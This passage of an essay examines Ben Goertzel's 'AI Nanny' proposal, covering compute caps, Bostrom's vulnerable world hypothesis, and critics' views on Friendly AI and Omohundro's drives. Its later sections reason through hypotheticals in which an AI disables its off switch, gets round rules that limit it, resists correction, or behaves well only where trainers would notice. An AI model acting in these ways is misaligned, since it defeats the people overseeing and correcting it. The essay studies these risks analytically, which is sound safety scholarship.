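Aguirre's plan would begin in the United States. The government would tell companies to stop any training above the cap, and within about a year it would require them to register all training above 10²⁵ operations. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Aguirre thinks such an agreement could be enforced, which is a separate question from whether the countries would make one. He thinks a handful of companies could do most of the work, and that regulators would need to know how people were using the chips but not see their data or AI models.

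This is a good answer to Goertzel's example of the United States stopping alone while China and Russia carried on, because Aguirre never supposed that one country could stop alone. But it depends on the fact that AGI requires a huge stock of special chips, which nobody could take for granted in 2011. Goertzel expected AGI to come from a carefully designed architecture such as his own OpenCog, and if he had been right, people might have been able to build it without them.

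But Aguirre admitted that the caps would not work for long. He cited a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable AI, the requirement would fall about a hundredfold in five years, and a developer could stay under the cap of 10²⁷ and get results that would once have taken almost 10²⁹. The agency could lower the cap, but it would then have to police smaller and smaller clusters of computers, and in the end perhaps single chips, which would be closer to the intrusive surveillance that Aguirre hoped to avoid.

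Hardware limits might therefore gain years or perhaps decades, but hardly the 200 years Goertzel had in mind. Even a shorter delay could help, because he estimated that building a nanny would take a couple of decades, and people would need some other protection in the meantime. But Aguirre's plan would be hard to reconcile with a nanny. He thought AI was most dangerous when it combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a nanny would have all three. He wanted developers of such systems to guarantee that the risk was small before using them, and to stay under the caps in any case. Countries that adopted his rules would have to make an exception for the nanny or do without one.

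The case for enforceable limits is weaker in biology. The machines that synthesise DNA are a partial equivalent of the chip factory. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA as a service, so that people couldn't buy their own machines. He also suggested licences for amateur work, background checks on staff in some laboratories and stricter checks on customers. But he warned that such measures would cover only some of the possible dangers and might work only for a time, and they fail if the necessary materials are already everywhere. An engineered virus, unlike a chip, also copies itself, so people who had smuggled out one sample would need no factory.

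Limits on AI might indirectly reduce some biological risks. Aguirre wanted stricter rules for an AI that was expert in virology, even if it could do nothing else. But someone could accept Aguirre's whole argument about chips and still consistently agree with Goertzel that people could not stop a dangerous line of biological research. The case for a nanny would then rest more on engineered diseases than on rival AIs.

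### Easy nukes

Goertzel offered little evidence that destruction is becoming easier. He called it a clear trend and asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists. He admitted it wasn't obvious why they would, but he asked what such an alliance could do now and in a couple of decades.

Bostrom gave the worry a much more careful form. His best-known illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

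Szilard would have seen the danger and tried to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. Even if he convinced the American government and it closed every university physics department, the students and professors would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would find it independently. The government could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them, and broken glass would lie around for years. Before long, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would be destroying cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, society survives without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance and savage punishments. In the pessimistic version, it collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

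Bostrom generalised this story into the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has changed a great deal by then. He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

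The changes Bostrom had in mind concern three features of the present world, which he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't watch their citizens closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, which means the threat of punishment would not stop them. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belonged to this last group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

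How many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagined that a team of five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team would need to succeed.

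Bostrom's hypothesis supports Goertzel's premise only indirectly, because either could be true without the other. Goertzel asserted that destruction is becoming steadily easier and that this trend is already visible. Bostrom hypothesised that at least one disastrous invention lies ahead. He left open whether this is true, but thought that nobody could reasonably be confident that it was false. Destruction might become easier every year without ever becoming easy enough to devastate civilisation, or one unlucky discovery might make such devastation possible without any earlier trend.

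The economist Robin Hanson doubted the trend in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom (Hanson 2018). He wrote that people often warn of small groups doing more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" to argue that designing policy around very unlikely disasters may lead to bad policy.

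The complaint about data is stronger against Goertzel than against Bostrom, since Goertzel called the trend clear and gave no figures. It doesn't refute him, because records of past attacks show what people have done, and very few people have tried to kill as many others as they could. In Bostrom's story, deaths from home-made nuclear bombs would have stayed at zero until shortly after Szilard's idea became public, so no data series would have given a warning. The point about bad cases is harder for both of them to answer, because a nanny would govern everybody's daily life for up to 200 years to prevent catastrophes that may never become possible.

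Bostrom described other dangers that don't involve small groups. A new weapon might favor whoever strikes first so heavily that two frightened states would each be tempted to attack. Or millions of people might each do something slightly harmful, such as burning fossil fuels, that adds up to disaster. Goertzel's premise about individuals and groups doesn't clearly cover these cases. They would strengthen his argument, since a nanny with worldwide control could deal with states and large populations as well as terrorists. Hanson's complaint about the missing trend also doesn't apply to them.

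### Monitoring with and without a nanny

Goertzel's claim that humans will be less and less able to monitor technology is hard to reconcile with his remark that surveillance is advancing very fast, because better cameras and software would help the police as well as an AI Nanny.

Bostrom showed how far this could go with a sketch he called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software interprets the pictures and sound in real time and alerts a human officer to suspicious behaviour. The officer can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to around $140 a person each year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global economic output. He thought a state making full use of existing technology could already prevent a considerable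 share of "easy nukes" disasters, and he expected its abilities to improve. He was less sure about monitoring online activity, because of encryption, but he noted that cameras in the physical world could record whatever people typed or read on a screen.

This scheme is nightmarish, and Bostrom did not recommend it. But it shows that nearly total surveillance is possible without a superhumanly intelligent AI. The trend may therefore be the opposite of the one Goertzel assumed, at least where the dangerous activity is easy to see.

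Even very accurate software would flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass murder, and that the software correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people. Among eight billion people, it would flag about eight million innocent ones and no more than 8,000 plotters. The human officers would have about a thousand false alarms for every real one. Even in Bostrom's scenario, where home-made bombs have already destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up only a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

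Whoever runs the surveillance has to tell an ordinary biology experiment from the first step towards a plague, and more cameras won't help with that. This is probably the best reason to want an intelligence greater than our own in charge. Goertzel didn't put the point this way, but he complained that regulators were slow and unsophisticated as well as poorly informed. A nanny that understood research better than the researchers could clear most false alarms immediately. Narrow AI might also learn to do that, and the more of this work it can do, the weaker his premise becomes.

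Bostrom raised a problem of timing that affects both kinds of watcher. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to kill millions. The world would then have days or hours to react, but building a surveillance system and winning support for it would take many years. People would have to build it before they knew what they needed it for. The same is true of a nanny, which would take longer to build.

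Bostrom concluded that very effective policing within states and strong global governance would together protect the world from most black balls, and that technological progress could then safely continue. Goertzel wanted much the same protection from the nanny, but Bostrom was more cautious about recommending it. He treated the vulnerable world hypothesis as one reason in favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that the hypothesis is true, and he said that people must weigh it against other dangers, including despotism that nobody could overthrow. The nanny's supporters must also weigh its protection against these dangers.

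### A long delay and a permanent ban

Goertzel proposed a temporary nanny because of his one value judgement, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable. In the article, he supported this judgement only with his hopes for what technology may bring. Bostrom gave it some support when he wrote that a complete end to technological development would amount to an existential catastrophe. He called this outcome permanent stagnation and classed it with human extinction because in both cases humanity would permanently lose most of its potential.

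That reasoning applies to a permanent halt and hardly at all to a long one. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, all of which would be equally good after a successful singularity. A delay of 200 years would lose at most 0.02 per cent of the total, and would be worth accepting if it raised the chance of success from 50 per cent to a little over 50.01 per cent. A permanent halt would lose everything, so "permanent or very long" groups together two options whose losses can differ enormously.

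People who care mainly about those alive today would consider a 200-year delay as bad as a permanent one if they and everyone they know would be dead by the end of it. Bostrom observed in a note that someone who cares a great deal about existing people will see the world continually losing value as those people die. Without the nanny's mandate to abolish involuntary death, Goertzel's distinction between a temporary nanny and a permanent one would mean little to people with this view.

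A long delay can also become permanent. Goertzel called 200 years "a somewhat arbitrary number", and if people still had no safe way to launch a singularity by then, his first suggestion was to restart the nanny for another couple of hundred years. If each 200-year term had a one in ten chance of producing a safe way, people would need ten terms on average, or 2,000 years.

The judgement is also about new technologies in general, and permanently banning just one of them would be a much smaller loss. Aguirre argued that people could get almost everything they want from AI by building tools that lack full autonomy, generality or superhuman intelligence. If he is right, people could still cure diseases and make scientific discoveries without ever building AGI. This would presumably not satisfy Goertzel, who hoped that some copies of himself would merge with vastly more powerful AI minds while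 others stayed much as he was, which no tool could offer him. His premise rules out a permanent ban on AGI only for people who share a hope like this.

Even for them, it is no reason to prefer a nanny to limits on hardware. Aguirre didn't want a permanent ban either. He would let people build more powerful systems later if they understood the science well enough to do it safely and had decided together to do it.

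### How likely the nanny must be to work

When critics pointed out risks, Goertzel replied that the question was whether the nanny was better than the alternatives. Four numbers are enough to state that comparison. Let q be the chance of a good outcome if nobody tries to build a nanny, g the chance if there is a nanny and it works, f the chance after a failed attempt, and s the chance that the nanny works. People who try will face the chance g with probability s and the chance f otherwise, so trying is better when

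s × g + (1 − s) × f > q.

As long as g is greater than f, this is the same as

s > (q − f)/(g − f).

Nobody knows the true values, so these are only illustrations. A moderate optimist might say that q is 0.5, g is 0.8 and f is 0.2. The right side is then 0.3 divided by 0.6, so the nanny must have a better than even chance of working. A pessimist might say that q is 0.2, g is 0.8 and f is 0.1. The right side is then 0.1 divided by 0.7, so a chance of about 0.14 is enough. If a nanny had a 45 per cent chance of working, the pessimist should therefore try to build it but the optimist should not.

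Goertzel's premises about technology, destruction and monitoring are reasons to think q is low. But q has to be the chance under the best available alternative, which may be something other than doing nothing. If the pessimist believed that hardware limits like Aguirre's would raise q from 0.2 to 0.4, the nanny would need a chance of about 0.43, three times what it needed before. An alternative can therefore weaken the case for a nanny considerably even if it is far from safe.

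The value of f matters too, though Goertzel wrote least about it. If a failed attempt did no harm, f would equal q, and any chance of success would justify trying. Chalmers gave a reason to think f is lower than q. In his 2012 reply, he called Goertzel's paper "very interesting" and said the idea deserved serious consideration, but he thought Goertzel had not considered the danger that a more intelligent ordinary AI would make the nanny obsolete by the time it was ready.

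Chalmers wondered whether a worldwide Manhattan Project for the nanny, with far greater resources than any other project, could avoid this. Goertzel had also mentioned the Manhattan Project, to show what people can achieve when they want to win a war. Chalmers found it far from clear that coordination on such an enormous scale was feasible, and he thought the risks were enormous. He wrote that a single rogue project that broke away before the nanny was complete could lead to worse consequences than if nobody had tried.

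He didn't explain how, but it is easy to imagine. The nanny's builders would need to know how to make an AGI before they could make a safe and limited one, and thousands of people might share that knowledge. A group that left could skip the safeguards and finish first. If this possibility lowered the pessimist's f from 0.1 to zero, the nanny would need a chance of 0.25 instead of 0.14. With the optimist's f also at zero, it would need 0.625.

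Chalmers's worry also lowers s, since a nanny that became obsolete would have failed. Goertzel's premise that a nanny is much easier to build than a positive singularity implies only that s is higher than the chance of building a friendly superintelligence directly, so s could still be low. Others disputed even that. LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought building a safe nanny would require first solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

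## Is a nanny easier to build than Friendly AI?

Muehlhauser and Salamon object to Goertzel's premise that a nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI, or any other technology, with a "predictably high probability" of launching a full positive singularity. The only such design he discussed in any detail was Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Goertzel thought that recent trends strongly implied his premises about technology, destruction and monitoring, but he said of this one only that it "seems commonsensical". His plan depends on it, because if a safe nanny takes as much knowledge to build as a Friendly AI, people with that knowledge could build the Friendly AI straight away.

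### Goertzel's case

Someone had told Goertzel that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AGI that keeps its friendly goals. He found this "wholly implausible", mainly because of what can go wrong when an AI rewrites itself. The program it changes contains its goals and the machinery that interprets them and decides on further changes. Each version has to design a successor more capable than itself and judge correctly that the successor has the same goals. If each rewrite independently has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact, they have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten rewrites but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. An AI on its way to superintelligence might go through far more than a hundred, so its builders would want something close to a proof that its goals would survive.

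Goertzel wasn't sure that anybody could solve this problem. Even if somebody did, he expected many engineering problems that no one can foresee yet. He also thought that some uncertainty would remain whatever the builders did, because they would be creating something far more intelligent than themselves. A nanny with a strong inhibition against rapid self-improvement seems to avoid most of these difficulties, because it would stay roughly as its builders made it, at a level they could hope to understand. Goertzel called the remaining work "merely" a very difficult and very large project in science and engineering.

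Goertzel had worked on Friendly AI himself. In January 2012 he told Muehlhauser about GOLEM, his design for a superintelligence that modifies itself heavily and might still keep its original goals. He would ideally create GOLEM if computing power were no limit, but he didn't know whether anyone would ever be able to build it. GOLEM is some evidence that Friendly AI is hard, since Goertzel tried to design one and ended up with something that might never run, but it doesn't show whether a nanny is easy.

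Goertzel's standard is uneven here too, because he requires a predictably high probability of a positive singularity but no particular reliability from the nanny. The premise that a nanny is easier to build supports his plan only if it refers to a nanny that people could reasonably trust with the world, and his common sense is a poorer guide to how hard that would be.

Goertzel divided the complaint that the research is too difficult into two parts. The first, "AGI is hard", is that nobody may be able to build an AGI slightly more intelligent than people. The second, "nannifying an AGI is hard", is that nobody may be able to turn such an AGI into a nanny.

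Goertzel answered the first complaint by citing a survey of experts at AGI-09, the 2009 meeting of a conference series he had founded. He reported that at least a "nontrivial plurality" of professional AI researchers thought human-level AGI was possible within the next few decades, with slightly superhuman AGI following shortly afterwards. But researchers who attend a conference on AGI are probably more hopeful about it than their colleagues, and a plurality can be well under half. The survey also hardly matters to the comparison, because a Friendly AI would be an AGI too, so the difficulty of AGI counts equally against both designs.

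The comparison therefore depends on the second complaint, which Goertzel thought applied more to some architectures than others. He expected little trouble with systems such as OpenCog, MicroPsi and LIDA, which combine many components along lines suggested by cognitive science and include explicitly stated goals. The builders of such a system would know where its goals are and could write the nanny's goals there. He expected more trouble with an AGI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked and represented things. His intuition was that a system of the first kind would probably arrive first. He was building one himself, so he had a stake in these judgments, though that doesn't make them wrong.

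### What his critics replied

Anissimov challenged Goertzel's certainty in the April 2011 interview, and by the time of the article Goertzel had softened it. He wrote that it wasn't entirely clear that creating a nanny was plausible but that it "probably is". Anissimov also said in the interview that people underestimate superintelligence because they imagine humans are at the top of the scale of intelligence. He thought humans were among the stupidest possible species that could have launched a civilisation. One reader wondered how he could know that from a sample of one. But if Anissimov was right, the human level has no special significance for machines, and a project that could reach it might find it difficult to stop just above it.

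Goertzel had been arguing with people at the Singularity Institute about what he called its "Scary Idea", the claim that a superhuman AGI is almost sure to destroy humanity unless its builders carefully base it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. By his account, Salamon made this claim to a class that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University in 2010. If the claim is true, Goertzel's premise that a nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI could be correct but useless, because anyone who built a nanny before the theory was ready would almost certainly kill everybody.

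When Goertzel asked Salamon for an argument, she said that very few possible minds would be friendly to humans, so a mind picked at random would have effectively no chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to pick one at random. He wanted to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. According to him, Salamon then fell back on saying that the risk was above zero and that people should be careful when so much was at stake.

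Goertzel was right that the fraction of possible minds that are friendly doesn't determine the chance of building a friendly one, just as the fraction of possible arrangements of metal that can fly doesn't determine how safe an airliner is. But aircraft designers do well because they understand flight and can test their work. How much good intentions improve on a random choice depends on how well the builders can control the result, and the two sides disagreed about how much control they would have.

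Anissimov promised to write a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea, but by March 2012 Goertzel was still waiting for it. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody there had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. So in 2012 the claim that would have most weakened the case for the nanny had little published support.

Muehlhauser and Salamon made a more modest claim in their chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays. Goertzel, who read the chapter before publication, described it as suggesting that a nanny would likely need goals that persist under radical self-modification. GreaterWrong's summary makes the broader claim that a nanny "will require" solutions to most or all of Friendly AI's problems. Goertzel complained that Muehlhauser and Salamon dismissed his idea too quickly and gave no reasoning.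 He thought people could probably build a nanny significantly more intelligent than humans without an architecture designed for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser agreed that the idea deserved several papers. He and Salamon wrote that people working on AI safety would very much appreciate the extra time, but they doubted that a nanny would be easier to build than Friendly AI.

### The problems a nanny shares with Friendly AI

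One reason for the broader version of their claim is that both designs need somebody to specify goals in terms a machine can act on. Muehlhauser told Goertzel that what humans want is complex and fragile, and that people are still confused about what it is. Even the nanny's apparently simple mandate to help abolish involuntary death depends on what people want, because a death is involuntary only if the person didn't want to die. The nanny could reduce the number of involuntary deaths by curing diseases or by persuading the sick that they would rather be dead. Its builders would have to rule out the second method, along with any other unacceptable methods that nobody had thought of yet.

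A machine can also understand its goals correctly but pursue them in its sensor data rather than in the world. In a comment on the second part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue, one reader pointed out that an AI has access to the world only through its sensors. An AI that is supposed to make paperclips might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and count the reflections. The reader thought that giving a machine goals about the real world was a very hard problem, separate from making it good at achieving well-defined goals, and used this to argue that fears about dangerous AI were overblown. But the nanny's goals are all about the real world, so its builders can't make one without solving this problem. A nanny whose only goal was to lower its own disease statistics could bring them to zero by closing the clinics that report cases.

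A nanny or a Friendly AI would be powerful enough to do enormous harm by mistake, and people might be unable to correct it. Goertzel called imprecise goals "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His design required the nanny to be open-minded about the possibility that it had misinterpreted its goals, but he admitted that it might misinterpret this requirement too. His plan to test the nanny first is sensible, but testing it with little power can't show how it would behave with much more.

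Still, the nanny would spare its builders some of the work. They could avoid the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable through thousands of rewrites, so long as the nanny really didn't rewrite itself. They also wouldn't have to predict the behaviour of a mind vastly beyond their own, or decide what a good future for humanity looks like. Yudkowsky wanted a specialised AI to make that decision, whereas a nanny only has to keep the choice open while people think about it. Goertzel could have made more of this advantage, since people who disagree deeply about the best possible world may still agree that nobody should release a plague.

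But the nanny's builders would also have to keep it limited for up to 200 years while it keeps control of a world full of people trying to build something better. The builders of a Friendly AI wouldn't have this job, because their AI can become as intelligent as it needs to be to deal with a rival. When Goertzel asked for the missing reasoning, Muehlhauser questioned this part of the nanny's design. He said he tended to accept the argument that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves because that makes them better able to achieve their goals. If he was right, the nanny would have a reason to improve itself, which its builders were relying on it not to do.

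### Omohundro's drives

That argument comes from Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that an AI with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because certain tendencies, which he called drives, will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design (Omohundro, 2008). He expected such a system to try to improve itself, act rationally, preserve its goals, avoid fooling itself with counterfeit success, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. A year earlier, in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) had argued that self-improving systems converge on the kind of rational agent described in John von Neumann's work on economics, and that they show drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

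Goertzel called the later paper "an instant classic" but said its arguments were mainly evolutionary. He thought they applied to an AI that has to compete for survival with others about as intelligent and powerful as itself, because those that grabbed resources would tend to outlast those that didn't. The nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences or aliens arrived, so the arguments wouldn't apply to it.

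It is easy to check whether the argument really needs competition. Imagine a nanny alone in the world with one goal, to abolish a certain disease. It has a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, but people would have only a 20 per cent chance of finishing the job without it. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that they will switch it off. Its overall chance of seeing the disease abolished is then

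0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

If the nanny disables its off switch, its chance of finding a cure rises to 0.9. It therefore has a reason to protect itself, even though it has no rivals, ancestors or fear of death. It also has a reason to become more intelligent and to acquire computers and laboratories, which would help it find a cure whether or not anyone else wanted them.

Goertzel misdescribed the argument, or at least the best version of it. According to the paper's abstract, Omohundro derives the drive to self-improvement from the fact that a system seeks goals. Competition would strengthen the drives, but they don't depend on it.

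In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (April 2012), Muehlhauser agreed that the future was unlikely to consist of separate AGIs competing for resources, but said he had never thought the argument required it. He preferred the version in Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that obtaining certain things makes an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

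Goertzel accepted the first half of the thesis but denied that the second followed, because something may be useful for a goal without every agent that has the goal pursuing it. He thought the inference made sense if a process like natural selection produced the agents, but not if people engineered them carefully. Muehlhauser replied that planning is what makes a system intelligent. An intelligent system works out what will lead to its goals instead of just carrying out fixed responses to fixed situations, so it will notice that resources and self-improvement are useful. He argued that people could add rules against pursuing them, but a superhuman AGI would see that it could do better by getting round the rules.

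Goertzel answered that a "wide range" of goals isn't nearly all feasible goals, and that nobody can infer what a particular carefully built AGI will do from a tendency across a wide range. He had a point about how people use the argument. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, for example, says that a few goals are instrumental to almost all possible final goals and concludes that all advanced AIs will pursue them, a much stronger claim than the thesis Goertzel was criticising. Even Benson-Tilsen and Soares, of the Singularity Institute's successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, was still asking whether the theory was sound.

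But this gives little reason to think the nanny wouldn't seek power. We can judge what it would do from its goals, without knowing what almost all possible agents would do, and its goals are about as likely to produce Omohundro's drives as any goals could be. Ending disease and scarcity takes vast resources, and preventing dangerous technologies takes power over everyone who might develop them. Goertzel even wrote the drive for power into the design, as the goal of staying ahead of every human for 200 years.

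Goertzel has a better defence in Omohundro's abstract, which describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The nanny's inhibitions are explicit counteraction. Goertzel also listed them among the nanny's goals, whereas Muehlhauser spoke of hard-wired rules that stand between an AGI and its goals. A clever planner would plausibly look for a way round such rules. But if the nanny really has the goal of not rapidly becoming more intelligent, getting round that inhibition would mean failing at one of its own goals.

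In the switch example, disabling the switch raises the nanny's chance of success by 0.21. If success is worth 1 and the nanny loses c by doing something most people would oppose, it leaves the switch alone when c is greater than 0.21. So the drives don't guarantee that the design will fail, but its builders must make each inhibition strong enough to outweigh everything the nanny could gain by ignoring it, including gains they haven't imagined.

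The nanny's builders must also describe correctly what they are inhibiting. Besides building a separate, more intelligent system, the nanny might buy a thousand times as many computers and run the same program faster. Whether that breaks the rule depends on what "modifying" and "general intelligence" mean, and a machine with a strong reason to think faster would have a constant incentive to read those terms narrowly. The builders can avoid the problem of designing goals that survive radical self-modification, but only if they first specify the restraint well enough that a superhuman planner can't follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Friendly AI poses the same specification problem, but the problem is smaller for the nanny, which is supposed to be less intelligent and to have less to gain from each loophole. Goertzel's premise that a nanny is easier to build therefore still holds,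 though in a weaker form.

### Would the nanny keep its goals at all?

Critics also asked Goertzel why the nanny wouldn't drop its goals and make itself a dictator. He told them not to anthropomorphise. The saying that power corrupts is about human psychology, he wrote, and humans aren't built as rational, goal-oriented systems. He saw no reason why an AI given an architecture that inclines it to pursue certain goals should automatically be inclined to change them. Omohundro would have agreed on this point, since he expected an advanced AI to have a drive to preserve its goals.

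But by March 2012 Goertzel was telling Muehlhauser that he doubted a superintelligence could exist with the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with many other processes in an intelligent system, he said, so it may be impossible to build a highly intelligent system in the real world that is driven strictly by explicit goals. Some of its behaviour would come from implicit processes, unconscious in a sense, that interact with the world in complicated ways. Such systems might naturally drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

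It may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the nanny. The nanny proposed in 2011 is supposed to calculate all its actions from explicit goals, and people are supposed to trust it for up to 200 years. An inhibition against modifying its goals might stop it from deciding to change them, but wouldn't obviously stop drift, which needs no decision. Even slow drift would matter over such a long time. If the nanny had a one in a thousand chance each year of drifting somewhere dangerous, the chance of this happening within 200 years would be about 18 per cent.

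Goertzel might reply that systems drift away from stupid goals, and that protecting humanity isn't a stupid goal. He told Muehlhauser that, roughly, a goal is stupid if a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it after interacting flexibly with the universe and revising its top-level goals in the light of experience. The mandate to end disease might pass this test. It is much less clear that a free and intelligent mind would arrive at the goals that make the nanny safe, which are to stay at its present level of intelligence and to give up control of the world on a fixed date. One reader of the 2011 article had made a cruder version of this objection, calling a strong inhibition against modifying preprogrammed goals an oxymoron because he thought nothing so constricted could be really intelligent.

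In April, Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about this more generally. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Goertzel instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and final goals are closely connected in practice. He thought that if somebody tried to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi, it would very likely end up pursuing some less idiotic goal. A reader replied that plenty of intelligent people have happily devoted themselves to pi, finding patterns in its digits and building computers to calculate more of them.

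If goals depend on intelligence, then as a nanny slowly became more intelligent over two centuries, its goals might gradually change too. Goertzel could hope the change would be for the better, but then the list of seven goals gives people much less assurance than it seems to.

Muehlhauser saw no reason why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and replace it, especially since keeping its goals would help it achieve them. If so, the nanny's goals would be more secure, but any mistakes its builders made in them would be more dangerous, because it would still be following its original instructions after 200 years and would have a reason to resist correction from the first day. Goertzel needs a nanny that keeps its goals because it is a rational, goal-driven system, without doing the other things Omohundro expected of such systems. That may be possible, but Goertzel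 didn't explain how to build one.

### Trained networks

Goertzel had tied the ease of nannifying an AGI to his expectation that the first one would have explicit goals and designers who understood it. The leading AI systems are instead neural networks. Their developers train them on enormous quantities of data, then on examples and feedback until they mostly behave as intended, rather than writing down their knowledge and goals. The resulting network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can point to where the goals are among them. Researchers can partly work out what some of the numbers do, but the designers are much closer to those in the scenario Goertzel worried about, who copy a brain without really understanding it.

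Turning an AGI into a nanny now looks harder, by Goertzel's own test, than he thought in 2011. A developer could give a network the seven goals as written instructions and train it to follow them. But good behaviour in training wouldn't show what the network had learned. It might have learned to avoid actions that most people would oppose, or to avoid actions that its trainers would notice and mark down. Its behaviour could look the same in either case until it controlled the surveillance cameras.

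Testing would provide only limited assurance that a nanny was safe. If a system makes no serious mistake in 1,000 independent trials, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 in 1,000. Within that limit, a nanny that made a million decisions a day could still make nearly 3,000 serious mistakes daily. To lower the limit to one a day, its builders would need about three million trials without a failure. Even those results would count only if the trials resembled the real task of controlling the world, which nobody can rehearse.

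Trained networks have one advantage that Goertzel didn't discuss in the article. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing learns a great deal about what people mean. It would probably recognise that nobody who proposed abolishing involuntary death meant persuading sick people to want to die. This makes it easier to build a machine that understands its goals as people intended them, but not necessarily one that acts on that understanding. Muehlhauser's planner would also know what its builders had meant.

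Goertzel's own system would have been less transparent than the 2011 article suggests. In January 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps half of the OpenCog design. He expected the finished program to be a childlike mind, and he thought teaching it would matter as much as programming it. Much of its behavior would then have come from experience. Its designers could have read its list of goals, but they would have had to watch it to learn how it had come to interpret them.

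All this makes a nanny harder to build, but Friendly AI has become harder too, and Goertzel's premise is that a nanny is the easier of the two. People can't prove that a network's goals will survive a thousand self-redesigns if they can't find those goals in the network. A nanny that doesn't redesign itself would at least give them one system to study. The premise may therefore still be true, but it gives less support to the plan, because the decision to try building a nanny depends on its own chance of working.

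Goertzel acknowledged that both sides relied mostly on intuition. At the end of his exchange with Muehlhauser, he said he had a strong intuition that OpenCog could become a human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but that he could fully defend by argument only the claim that this seemed plausible. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, whereas banning someone else's work takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was commenting on the institute's chances of stopping projects like his. But a nanny would ban other people's work all over the world, so by his own account its proponents need much more than an intuition that it would be easier to build than Friendly AI.

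## Who would install it: one power or many governments

Some people who discussed the idea with Goertzel complained that an AI Nanny would in practice require a world government. "OK, yes it would … sort of," he answered in the 2011 article. In a few sentences, he described two conceivable ways to get a nanny running. A single party could create and install it without asking anybody's permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they did at the time.

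The AI Nanny would use cameras, robots and building controls in every country, so each government would have to give it access, or it would have to take access by force.

### Installing it without asking

Goertzel doesn't say who the single party might be. A company might build a nanny, but a government that found out could seize it, so the most likely candidate is a powerful state. That state would have to finish before anyone else, stop its rivals from interfering in the meantime, and then connect the nanny to equipment in countries that had never agreed to it. This approach is attractive because one government could choose a design and build it without having to negotiate.

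Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, later examined a very similar plan, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The argument for it is that the United States should race to build superintelligence because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accepted this for the sake of argument, and wrote that an American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia and give them good reason to attack it before it was finished. The two states might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Rivals would hold back only if they didn't understand what superintelligence could do, if the project stayed secret, or if they expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman thought a project this large probably couldn't stay secret.

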